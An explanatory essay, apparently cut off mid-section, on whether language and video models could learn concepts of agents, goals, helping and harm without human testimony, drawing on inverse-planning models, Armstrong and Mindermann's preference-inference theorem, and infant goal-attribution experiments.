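# How far language models' concepts of agents, goals and harm depend on human testimony

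## Learning about agents by being told and by watching

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text. When asked about a story, they produce fluent accounts of why a character lied, who got hurt and who was at fault. Much of their training text is testimony, meaning what people say or write about the world, including their conclusions about what others want, believe, suffer or deserve. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far understanding such matters depends on testimony, and how much of that understanding a learner could build from sights and sounds alone.

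### One scene, filmed and written down

Suppose a camera films a boy in a playground shoving a girl, who falls and cries. The clip lasts three seconds, at 30 frames a second. In ordinary high definition, each frame is a grid of about two million points with three colour values each, so the clip contains about 560 million numbers. None of them marks where the boy ends and the fence begins, and the camera records the leaves behind the children in the same way as it records the children.

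Suppose a boy and a girl collide in a three-second film and the girl falls. A witness writes, "The boy bullied her. He shoved her over because he thought she had broken his toy, and he hurt her." Nearly every word settles something that the film leaves open. The grammar identifies the boy as the one who acted. "Shoved", unlike "bumped into", means the contact was deliberate. "Because he thought" supplies a motive and a belief, and hints that the belief may be mistaken. "Hurt" means that she was harmed, and "bullied" that he did wrong. The witness may be mistaken about all this, since the film would also fit a rough game or a boy pushing a girl clear of a swing. Even so, the account gives its reader an interpretation that someone with only the film would have to work out.

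Five abilities go into such an interpretation:

- Detecting agents: telling things whose behaviour is best explained by their pursuit of goals (the children) from things that merely move (the swing).
- Attributing goals: explaining or predicting a movement by what the mover is trying to bring about.
- Attributing beliefs: expecting people to act on what they take to be true. The usual check is a false-belief task, which tests whether someone expects a person to act on a mistaken belief and not on the facts.
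- Recognising help and harm: telling whether someone has become better or worse off, measured against some baseline and some standard of how well they are doing. A boy who pushes a girl out of the path of a car bruises her, yet leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been.
- Judging actions good or bad: reaching a value judgement, a verdict on the act or its outcome. An accomplished bully recognises harm very well and does not mind it.

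Competence at one task involving agents is weak evidence of competence at another, and fluent writing about agents is weak evidence of competence at any of them. UCLA Health describes a test in which researchers showed several leading AI models a few dots arranged to suggest a human figure in motion, a pattern that even newborns can recognise as human. Several models failed to identify a person, and one described the dots as a constellation of stars. Even the best of them failed when the researchers turned the image by 20 degrees.

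### Where the concepts came from, and where they could have come from

A language model trained on text alone got its concepts from text, because it had no other contact with the world. Whether a learner could have acquired the same concepts without text is a separate and open question. Someone who knows a city only from a map could have learned the street plan by walking, but not the boundaries of the voting districts, since nothing in the streets marks them. Concepts of agents, goals and harm may be learnable without text, like the street plan, or not, like the district boundaries, and the answer may differ among the five abilities.

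Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked which capacities a learner can acquire purely through cultural transmission and which require independent contact with the world, and they proposed using large models to find out. If a model trained only on other people's text can do something, then transmission can be enough to learn it. They compare this to an exam answer, which may show that a pupil understands the subject or only that the pupil remembers the lesson. The language models they tested are long out of date, but the logic of the test is sound. It addresses only whether testimony is sufficient, and testing whether testimony is necessary would require a learner that has contact with the world but no text. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild similarly treats building AI in general as an experiment that gives indirect evidence about how biological minds work.

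Infants seem natural candidates for that opposite experiment because they watch for months before they understand much speech, but they do not start from nothing. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out that no animal begins life with a randomly wired nervous system. Evolution supplies a structure that steers what the animal learns and how fast. The infant preference for faces, for example, comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background, but even this crude preference directs infants' attention to other people from the first day. Dupoux and colleagues also list direct gaze, displays of dominance, looming objects and heights among the situations that inherited detectors pick out in various species. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke goes further, proposing in her theory of core knowledge that infants have a few evolved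 systems for representing objects, agents and social beings.

An infant who passes a test of goal attribution before learning to talk shows that testimony is unnecessary for a creature with an infant's biological inheritance. A network that starts from random values and passes the same test after training on video alone would be stronger evidence, because it has neither the testimony nor the inheritance. Even that network would depend a little on human judgement, since engineers design it and people choose what to film and where to point the camera, generally based on what interests people.

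Testimony is also not sharply separate from other social information. A bystander's horrified face provides information about the shove without describing it, and a toddler can become interested in a toy just because another child is playing with it. Dupoux and colleagues rank forms of social learning from noticing where others look, through copying and demonstration, to teaching rules in language. Many mammals and birds are capable of the simpler forms, but only humans teach rules in language. A camera can record all of these except language, so a network trained on silent film receives no testimony in the strict sense but still has access to other people's reactions.

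### Training on text and training on video

Text and video models learn by variants of self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts hidden parts of its input, so nobody has to label the data. In the general form given by Dupoux and colleagues, a fixed recipe *G* turns each raw sample *x* into an input and a target, (*x*_in, *x*_tar) = *G*(*x*). Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average loss *L*(*f*_θ(*x*_in), *x*_tar) over all the data, where *L* measures how far the network's output *f*_θ(*x*_in) is from the target.

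Each training sample for a language model is a stretch of text. The input is its beginning, and the target is the next word or piece of a word. Freie Universität Berlin gives the example of "I went to the market to…", which a model may complete with "buy tomatoes" because many similar sentences continued that way. Similarly, a model will better predict the rest of "She was crying because he had…" if it has learned regularities about shoves, motives and injuries. Those regularities are in the text because its writers understood such things. Companies then use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant with chosen behaviour. According to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of human employees rate model outputs for this purpose. An assistant's value judgements therefore draw on both the people who wrote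 the text and the people who rated the outputs.

Models can learn from video in the same way, by predicting later or missing parts of the film. The simplest approach is to predict pixels, but if a ball could roll left or right, the guess that minimises the average squared error is a faint smear in both places, and early pixel predictors did produce blur. Newer generative models avoid much of this by sampling one possible future at a time, but they still have to fill in every detail. On a suburban street, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, a model working in pixels may focus on the motion of the leaves and miss the colour of the traffic light.

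A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts an internal representation of a film instead of its pixels. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the film into this representation, which is a list of numbers. Researchers then mask part of the film, and a second part, the predictor, uses the rest to predict the representation the whole film would have received. The representation can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the flutter of a leaf, without making the prediction worse. But the encoder could also leave out everything else and give every film the same representation, which would make prediction perfect but useless. This failure is called collapse. V-JEPA, Meta's video version, guards against it by distillation, in which a slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies the representations to be predicted. Researchers trained V-JEPA 2 this way on a million hours of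 unlabelled video and a million images. It is a video world model, a network trained to predict how a filmed scene continues, either in pixels or, as here, in an internal representation.

Such a network produces no words, so testing it requires a method that doesn't depend on them. Developmental psychologists already had one, the violation-of-expectation test, in which an infant sees two closely matched events, one of which breaks a rule. For example, a toy rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops the toy is either there or gone. If infants on average look longer at the empty stage, the experimenter infers that they expected the toy. For a video model, researchers replace looking time with prediction error, the distance between what the network predicted and what came next. The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* describes how a team from Meta and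 two French institutions used this method to test V-JEPA's grasp of physics.

An unfamiliar event can also produce a longer look or a larger prediction error, so the two events being compared must differ only in whether they follow the rule. The method also measures only what a viewer expects. That is enough for studying goals and beliefs, which make people's next movements predictable, but it is poorly suited to value judgements, because a viewer may fully expect a bully to shove someone and still condemn him.

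### Levine, LeCun and Gopnik on what text provides

Text and video are both abundant, and both allow self-supervised prediction, but language models have been more successful. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, noted that language models had changed a good deal of real work, while video generation was still used mostly for entertainment. Two years later, *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* still opened with the observation that large language models' success had not carried over as well to vision.

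In an essay of June 8, 2025, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, offered an explanation for why video models lag behind language models. In a passage that latentnumber (2025) picked out for an online discussion, he suggests that language models may have got their abilities by observing human minds at work, through text, and copying what those minds do. Training would then be "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", and the copy would lack whatever let people form the concepts in the first place. On this account, video models lag because film gives them no finished thoughts to copy, so they have to discover for themselves what language models could copy from text. Levine contrasts this explanation with the idea that minds acquire their abilities by an algorithm similar to next-word prediction. That idea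 is appealing because scientists favour theories that are simple and powerful, such as Hooke's law for springs, and next-word prediction is a simple algorithm that yields abilities resembling those of a mind.

Levine gave a slightly different reason in conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model trained to predict that video could learn about the psychology of crowds, or it could spend decades on ice particles and never get to the pedestrians. Text, by contrast, has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about." On this view, the difficulty is selecting what matters, and testimony is only one way to do that. Levine's own remedy is to give the system a purpose. A robot with a job to do has a reason to attend to some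 things and ignore others, just as a person who expects to take tennis lessons will learn more from a year of watching the sport. If he is right, the slow progress of passive video models does not show that concepts of agents and goals need testimony, because a need to act might also select what matters.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and AMI Labs, accepts that video models have lagged and blames the way people have built them. In *World Models*, a lecture given at Brown University, LeCun (2026) notes that house cats plan complicated actions and that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load the dishwasher without training. LeCun argues that they learn to do this from the plentiful data that comes in through the senses. A language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A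 four-year-old has received more data than that, about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, having been awake for about 16,000 hours with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying roughly a byte per second. LeCun proposes that video models predict representations instead of pixels.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a doubtful measure of information. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and Levine makes the same point about robot recordings, which take up enormous numbers of bytes but probably contain little information. A study by Meta and New York University, in which LeCun took part, gives some idea of how visual data compares with text. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* reports that the team trained single models from scratch on text and images together and found that vision needs disproportionately more data as models grow. From one billion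 parameters to 100 billion, the need for visual data relative to text rises 14-fold. The four-year-old has also spent much of those 16,000 hours being talked to. And nearly all of LeCun's examples involve handling objects and moving about, which is quite different from knowing that a shove was spiteful. In their paper with LeCun, Dupoux and Malik are more guarded. They and LeCun warn that learners who only observe struggle to tell causes from correlations, and their example of the highest form of social learning is adults explicitly teaching children social rules.

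Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, and her co-authors Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans class language models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies. Shalizi (writing as CRS, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that modifies how ideas pass from mind to mind. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter and is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot whether the boy was wrong to shove the girl is consulting many people who have written about shoving. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which restates the view, argues that it is a category mistake to see large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own.

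Farrell and colleagues' claim about where the models' material came from is hard to dispute, and it agrees with Levine's. It remains true even as the models become more capable. Farrell and colleagues also hold that large models have no conception of truth and falsity, but this is a claim about what the models are like now and does not follow from where their material came from. Second-hand knowledge can still be knowledge, as when people learn ancient history from books. Learning from text could also lead to the same concepts as learning by watching. Some researchers maintain that text and vision models converge on one representation of the world as they grow. If they do, how a model learns matters less than Levine supposes.

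The cultural view implies that concepts of wanting and hurting cannot have originated in testimony. Farrell and colleagues insist that transmission is worthless unless somebody first perceives the world, acts on it and forms new ideas about it, and the first people to speak of wanting and hurting had nobody to learn the concepts from. But those people had a long evolutionary inheritance, bodies that could be hurt and goals that others could thwart, and their descendants had thousands of generations to refine the vocabulary. A network learning from film has a single training run and no stake in the events it watches.

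## What observed behaviour can and cannot reveal about goals and harm

A film of people going about their day records how they move but not what they want. Viewers constantly infer what people want from how they move. If a woman walking down the street stops, turns round and runs back the way she came, a passer-by may suppose she has changed her mind about where to go, or has just posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this example to introduce a mathematical account of such inferences.

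Inverse planning means inferring goals by asking which goals would make a planner behave as observed. Baker and colleagues compare it to vision, which has to work back from an image to the scene, the reverse of what computer graphics does. An observer similarly has to work back from actions to the goals that produced them. The calculation uses no testimony about the person being watched, so it is a good way to find out how much movement alone can reveal and what an observer has to assume first.

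### From an action back to a goal

The calculation starts with the forward problem of how someone with known goals would act. Every outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it, and every action has a cost. The utility of an outcome minus the cost of reaching it is its net utility. A perfect planner would always choose the action with the highest net utility. Real people hesitate and make mistakes, so the model uses a noisy planner, which chooses better actions more often but not every time. The usual formula is

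P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × *U*(*a*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the net utility of action *a*, and β measures how reliable the planner is. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is very large the planner almost never errs. The example below sets β to 1.

Suppose someone can walk to A, which takes 2 units of effort, or to B, which takes 1. An observer thinks the person either values A at 5 units and B at 2, or values A at 2 and B at 5.

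| Hypothesis | Net utility of A | Net utility of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88 |
| Prefers B | 2 − 2 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁴) = 0.02 |

The person walks to A. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of this choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the observer started with even odds, the probability that the person prefers A is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.02), or about 98%. A walk to B would have raised the probability that the person prefers B to only about 89%, because B is easier to reach and people who prefer A sometimes settle for it. The observer can also predict the next choice by averaging over the two hypotheses. The chance of another walk to A is 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 86%.

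Baker and colleagues tested the method on 16 adults, who watched a dot cross a small maze. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, paused the animation partway, and asked how likely each place was to be its goal. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap. If the gap offered a short cut to one of the places, B, and the alien walked round the wall instead, it was probably not going to B. The viewers rated B less likely while the alien was still walking round. In the model that best matched their judgements, aliens take efficient routes and their goals usually stay the same but occasionally change.

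This inference depends mainly on the assumption that agents act efficiently. Psychologists have long proposed this assumption as a key principle of how people understand one another, as Liu and Spelke (2016) note. Infants seem to share it, but it is still an assumption. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed, meaning that the actions alone do not determine the answer, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge of what agents are like. In the example, the observer assumed two possible sets of values, an amount of effort for each walk, and an agent that plans well enough to mostly get what it wants. The walk to A is evidence of a preference for A only if all of these assumptions are true.

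### Helping and hindering as a weight on someone else's utility

Some goals concern other people's goals. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, represent helping and hindering by putting a weight on another agent's utility. In their model, a social agent *j* has the reward

*R*_j = ρ × E[*R*_i] − *c*_j,

where E[*R*_i] is the reward that *j* expects another agent *i* to get, *c*_j is the cost of *j*'s own action, and ρ is how much *j* cares about *i*. A positive ρ makes *j* a helper and a negative ρ makes *j* a hinderer.

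Suppose a locked gate blocks the way to A, so the person who prefers A has to settle for B, with a net utility of 1 instead of 3. A bystander can open the gate, but doing so lowers their own utility by 1. If the bystander has ρ = 1, opening it is worth 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 0 for doing nothing, and the noisy planner opens it with probability 0.73. If ρ = −1, opening it is worth −2 − 1 = −3, and the probability falls to 0.05. An observer who considers the two attitudes equally likely and then sees the bystander open the gate should be about 94% confident that the bystander is helping. But if the person had wanted B all along, the gate would have made no difference to them, and opening it would reveal nothing about the bystander's attitude. The observer therefore has to infer both people's goals together, as Ullman's model does.

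Help is hard to recognise by its appearance because identifying it requires joint inference. In Ullman and colleagues' scenarios, one agent could help another by pushing it along, clearing an obstacle or just stepping aside. Twenty adults watched clips in which a large agent and a small agent moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. Half the scenarios also had a boulder that only the large agent could move. The adults judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small one.

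Ullman and colleagues compared these judgements with the predictions of two models, one based on inverse planning and one that combined ten visual cues, such as the distance between the two agents and whether it was changing. The cue model matched people slightly better on the flower and the tree, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.90, against 0.79 and 0.77 for inverse planning. It did worse on helping and hindering, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.66, against 0.86 and 0.81, and it often rated the two about equally likely when people were sure which they had seen. When the researchers fitted the cue model to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.42.

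The inverse planning model also made a mistake in a scenario where the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards a flower it had almost reached, then went off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not, because a rational helper would not have spent effort on an agent that was nearly there already. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help others towards goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, which a rational helper in their model would not do either.

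### The PHASE animations and the SIMPLE model

The agents in these mazes moved from square to square, but real bodies have weight, run into things and get stuck in doorways. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) includes some of these physical constraints in its animations, using a physics engine and a planner to generate the movements of two agents. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 500 such videos and a model, SIMPLE, that interprets them.

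The videos follow the style of a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers saw moving geometric shapes as characters in a story. Two trapezoids, the agents, move among walls, coloured landmarks and circles, which they can drag if they are strong enough. Each agent has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red landmark or keeping the other agent away from it. The two may collaborate, act independently, compete for the same circle, or conflict because one is trying to stop the other.

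Ying and colleagues showed 100 of the videos to 200 people, who picked a goal for each agent from the list and classed the relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Their average accuracy was 0.78 for goals, where random guessing would give less than 0.03, and 0.89 for relationships. They also agreed closely with one another.

SIMPLE starts with a guess about both agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their physical strength. It simulates what two such agents would do in that room and compares the simulated paths with the filmed ones. The further apart the paths are, the less probable the guess. It then picks out a stretch where the simulation went wrong and uses it to propose a better guess. It runs 15 guesses in parallel through six rounds of this process.

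SIMPLE's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's on relationships, or on goals in three of the four kinds of scenario. Its uncertainty also correlated with theirs, at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. It did worse when the agents were competing for a circle, with an accuracy of 0.59 on goals against 0.76 for people, though the sample was small and its 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.77. In one of these videos, the green agent stole the blue circle to take it to its own landmark, and SIMPLE interpreted the theft mainly as an attempt to stop the red agent from succeeding. It classed harm that was a side effect as harm done on purpose, and people care a great deal about the difference.

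Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with two feedforward models, which go from the video to an answer without simulating anything. One was SocialGNN, a small network they trained on labelled PHASE videos. The other was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025 that newer models have since overtaken. Neither matched people's accuracy, and their correlations with people's judgements were below 0.6. SocialGNN tended to mistake a tug-of-war for teamwork, since in both cases two agents hold on to one circle and move together. It got none of the relationships right in the competing scenarios, while SIMPLE scored 0.91. Including physics also helped, as an inverse planner without it could tell when two agents had nothing to do with each other but identified their goals in those scenarios only 35% of the time.

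None of this shows how a learner could acquire the idea of an agent, because SIMPLE's designers built that idea in. They specified which shapes were agents, what goals were possible, how a planner pursues them and what counts as friendly or hostile. They also supplied the path of every object, so the program didn't have to detect objects in raw pixels. SIMPLE also uses the same kind of planner that generated the videos, an advantage that nobody watching real people has. A partial check suggests that the generated behaviour is lifelike. When volunteers steered the shapes by keyboard, viewers rated the behaviour 4.06 out of 5 for how human it seemed, compared with 3.98 for the generated videos.

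SIMPLE therefore shows that an observer who already has the concept of an agent can infer goals, helping and hindering from movement, without testimony. There is a similar Bayesian model for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animations based on infant experiments, but it also starts with the concept of an agent. A network that starts from random values would have to learn that concept from the film.

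### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

All these models assume that agents mostly get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which plays the part of the net utilities above, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and blunders. The person's policy π is what they would do in every possible situation. The observer knows the policy and has to find a pair that produces it:

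*p*(*R*) = π.

An observed policy π cannot by itself determine both an agent's reward function and its planner, which turns that reward function into a policy. Any reward function is compatible with π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

A more natural planner also causes trouble. In the worked example, the person who prefers A has net utilities of 3 for A and 1 for B. Suppose a perverse person has net utilities of −3 and −1, so that A is the worse option, but also has a reversed planner, which favours whatever has the lower net utility. This person chooses A with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), which is again 0.88. The two explanations also give the same probability for every other choice in every other situation, so more film cannot distinguish them, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged.

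Scientists usually deal with rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By this measure three absurd explanations, which they call degenerate pairs, do very well:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs what they do.
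- The person wants only to do whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants only to avoid doing what they in fact do, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any program for a sensible pair can also generate the person's behaviour, since running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. The reversed pair is also short, because it differs from the sensible one by two minus signs.

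Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, but offer only informal arguments for it. Their best example comes from an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's wants and errors would have to state how strong this bias is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

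The conjecture may be false. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if people are planners with wants and biases, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the sensible pair. The degenerate explanations would then be no shorter than the sensible one, though the reversed pair would still be about as simple.

The same trick could be used against physics, by explaining the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event. A sceptic might object that this doesn't worry physicists. But physicists mainly want to know what will happen, including under other conditions. Someone who wants to do the walker a favour needs to know whether to bring them A or B, and the two explanations of the walk to A give opposite answers.

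### Predicting people and knowing what is good for them

The theorem places no limit on prediction, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer can predict the person perfectly, and all the rival explanations make the same predictions. The reversed pair is less strange than it sounds. Engineers often write planners that minimise a cost instead of maximising a utility, and the two descriptions have the same mathematical form. The film does not show whether a high number is good or bad for the person.

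In practice, an observer sees only some of a person's behaviour and has to guess the rest. A list of the person's past movements is little help in predicting their path once a wall has been moved, but knowing their goal and what they try to avoid still allows a prediction. Training a network to predict film should therefore favour internal variables that work like goals, and the theorem does not rule this out. So a network may be able to learn to attribute goals from film.

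Observing a person's behaviour is not enough to establish what is good for them. An assistant's regret is the gap between what the person gets and the best they could have got. If the assistant knows the person's behaviour but not their reward function, then whatever it does, there is a possible reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. More observation does not help. The short essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that a superintelligent AI could have all the world's video feeds and all of Wikipedia and still infer that humans are fully rational. Such an AI would conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit is doing exactly what he wants.

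Knowing how someone reasoned might help identify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. A camera would record the same move in both cases, but not the different reasoning behind it.

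Yet people guess one another's wants all the time, and are often told they guessed right. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong argues that they can do this because humans share an evolved "empathy module", which supplies the missing assumptions. Two observers reach roughly the same view of a third person, and that person roughly agrees, because all three have similar brains. Armstrong adds that these modules work well only in familiar situations and vary somewhat between people and cultures. Americans, for example, tend to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians give more weight to the circumstances.

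Commenters on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* argued that only a few obvious constraints need to be innate. One said he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to refute the idea that he always does what he least wants. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that there are far too many to rule out one at a time. The sandwich argument also relies on the reader knowing that a stab wound is bad for people, and a network trained on film would need some source for that knowledge.

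Suppose the observer makes a weaker assumption, that everyone prefers less effort. A planner that favours lower net utility should then choose option A more often when A is further away, because the extra effort lowers A's net utility. People do the opposite, so film of their behaviour can rule this planner out. It can't rule out a person who wants nothing and merely follows a list, or many subtler mistakes about which choices are blunders. An inherited preference for less effort would still give an infant one way to tell higher utility from lower, and its own hunger and pain would give it another.

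People can also say what they want. Formally, this does not escape the theorem, because saying "I wanted A" is one more action, and the perverse person would say it too. An observer has to assume that people mostly know their own minds and speak sincerely, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. With that assumption, the observer can use testimony to settle much that movement leaves open. A novelist who writes that a man regretted his third drink is classifying the drink as a mistake, whereas a film of the evening would just show him having three drinks. Language models learn from enormous numbers of sentences like the novelist's.

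### What harm adds to goals

Ullman's weight ρ describes an agent that wants another to do badly, but people often harm others without wishing them ill, as the green agent did when it stole the circle. Whether someone has been harmed also depends on the baseline. In the locked gate example, a bystander who walks past does the person no harm if the baseline is a locked gate. But if the gate is normally open and the person has a right to use it, whoever keeps it locked lowers the person's utility by 2 units.

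Armstrong and Mindermann run into the same problem when they try to define what it means for a machine to override someone's wishes. They compare what the machine does with the best it could have done, and remark that there is "no natural zero or default". Their definition is too broad, because it counts a machine as overriding someone's wishes if it fails to make that person perfectly rational.

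Film can supply some baselines for judging harm. It can show how someone was before an event, and a network that predicts how scenes continue might estimate what would have happened without it. These two baselines can conflict, as with the girl a boy pushes out of the path of a car. The second also requires knowing what caused what, which is hard to learn only by watching. Other baselines depend on rights and promises, which film may not show at all. A woman who unlocks a bicycle and rides away looks the same whether she owns it or has borrowed it without asking.

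Judging harm also requires a standard of how well someone is doing. The utilities in inverse planning measure what drives a person's choices, and many researchers treat those utilities as the person's interests. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), preference-based approaches dominate the theory and practice of aligning AI with human values. Taking away a smoker's cigarettes harms him if the standard is his preferences, but helps him if it is his health. If the standard is how pleasant or painful his life is, the answer depends on how bad the withdrawal is and how much suffering he avoids later. Further observation of the smoker can improve the answer under each standard, but it cannot show which standard to use.

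An observer also cannot tell from choices alone how good or bad the options are for the person choosing. The noisy planner's probabilities depend only on differences in net utility, so someone who values A and B at 3 and 1 behaves exactly like someone who values them at −97 and −99. This ambiguity is a serious problem for identifying harm, because a person who chooses the less bad of two options may still be suffering badly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic, since it does not change which option the person prefers. An observer can learn more if the person has a third option, such as staying at home, but then has to know how good or bad staying at home is.

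States such as pain are even harder to learn about from observation, because a camera records only their signs. A child who has hurt her leg cries, limps and keeps away from the swing for a week, and adults come to comfort her. A network could learn that these signs go together and form an internal variable that predicts them all. This would be a more useful concept of injury than one based on tears alone, because it could help distinguish the child from a footballer who rolls on the ground and then sprints off. But it would miss pain that people hide, and it would not indicate that pain is unpleasant for whoever feels it. People can report hidden pain and describe what it is like, though their testimony is also a sign and they can fake it.

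An observer can recognise harm without judging it bad. In Ullman's model, a hinderer has to estimate the other agent's reward just as carefully as a helper does, and only the sign of ρ differs. *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* (2019) proposes that people can learn moral theories from perceptual input with no explicitly moral information because they use mental models of other agents to infer the intentions, beliefs and desires behind an action. Moral judgements are largely about these mental states, but two observers can agree on all of them and still reach different verdicts. When one trapezoid chases another, a viewer may correctly infer that the first wants to catch the second and that the second wants to get away. Whether the chase is wrong depends on further facts, such as whether the first is a bully or a police officer.

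## Infant and animal experiments on recognising agents and their goals

The computer models of Baker, Ullman and Ying can infer goals from movement because their designers gave them the idea of an agent and the assumption that agents avoid wasted effort. Young infants seem to have something like both before anyone could have explained either to them. Infants hear speech even in the womb, but according to Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, they don't confidently know the meanings of common words until about 14 months. A younger infant may recognise a few words but could hardly follow a sentence about what someone wants and why.

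Most of the experiments use habituation, a version of the violation-of-expectation test. The experimenter repeats an event until the infant loses interest and looks away sooner, then shows two altered versions and times how long the infant looks at each. The hard part is designing the two versions so that a longer look at one has only one likely cause.

### Woodward's reaching study

An infant watches a person sitting behind two toys, a bear on the left and a ball on the right, repeatedly reach for the bear. Once the infant has lost interest, the experimenter swaps the toys. The person then either reaches to the left again and grasps the ball, or reaches to the right for the bear. An infant who remembers the original action as a movement to the left should find the reach to the right surprising, while one who remembers it as getting the bear should be more surprised by the grasp of the ball.

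Amanda Woodward published this experiment in 1998, and *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo and colleagues, 2023) calls it a classic. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person grasped the ball, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of this pattern. The pattern did not appear in nine-month-olds when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy, or in six-month-olds when an inanimate device with finger-like parts grasped it.

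Csibra, a developmental psychologist who worked on the detour experiments below, thinks the result shows less than it seems to. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003), he argues that infants might merely associate the hand with the toy it ends up holding, without understanding that the person reached *in order to* get the toy.

In 2005 Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon tested whether infants attribute goals only to people, as the failures with the rod could suggest. They gave five-month-olds a version of Woodward's task in which a box that moved by itself replaced the person. The box went repeatedly to one of two objects. After the objects changed places, infants looked longer when the box approached the object it had not gone to before, so infants don't need to see a face or a hand to attribute a goal.

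Infants of this age also expect different physical behaviour from things that move themselves. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes a later experiment by Luo and colleagues with two groups of five-month-olds. The first group had seen a box move by itself, and the second had seen only a hand push it. Only the second group showed surprise when the box reversed direction, stayed still when something hit it, or hung in mid-air after a hand let go.

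### Gergely and Csibra's detour study

To judge whether an action is a means to an end, Csibra asks whether anyone would expect it when it was not needed. People uncork wine bottles to get at the wine, so we would not expect anyone to uncork an empty one. Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues (1995) based an experiment with 12-month-olds on this idea in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*.

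The infants watched an animation in which a ball reached another ball by jumping over an obstacle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. In one test event the ball jumped as before, and in the other it took the straight path. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had just watched that movement many times and the straight path was new. Csibra and colleagues later found the same effect in nine-month-olds.

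A control group saw the same two test events, but had first watched the ball jump while the obstacle stood behind it, so the jump served no purpose. These infants did not develop the same expectation. Jumping itself therefore cannot explain the long looks in the main experiment, since both groups saw the same jump.

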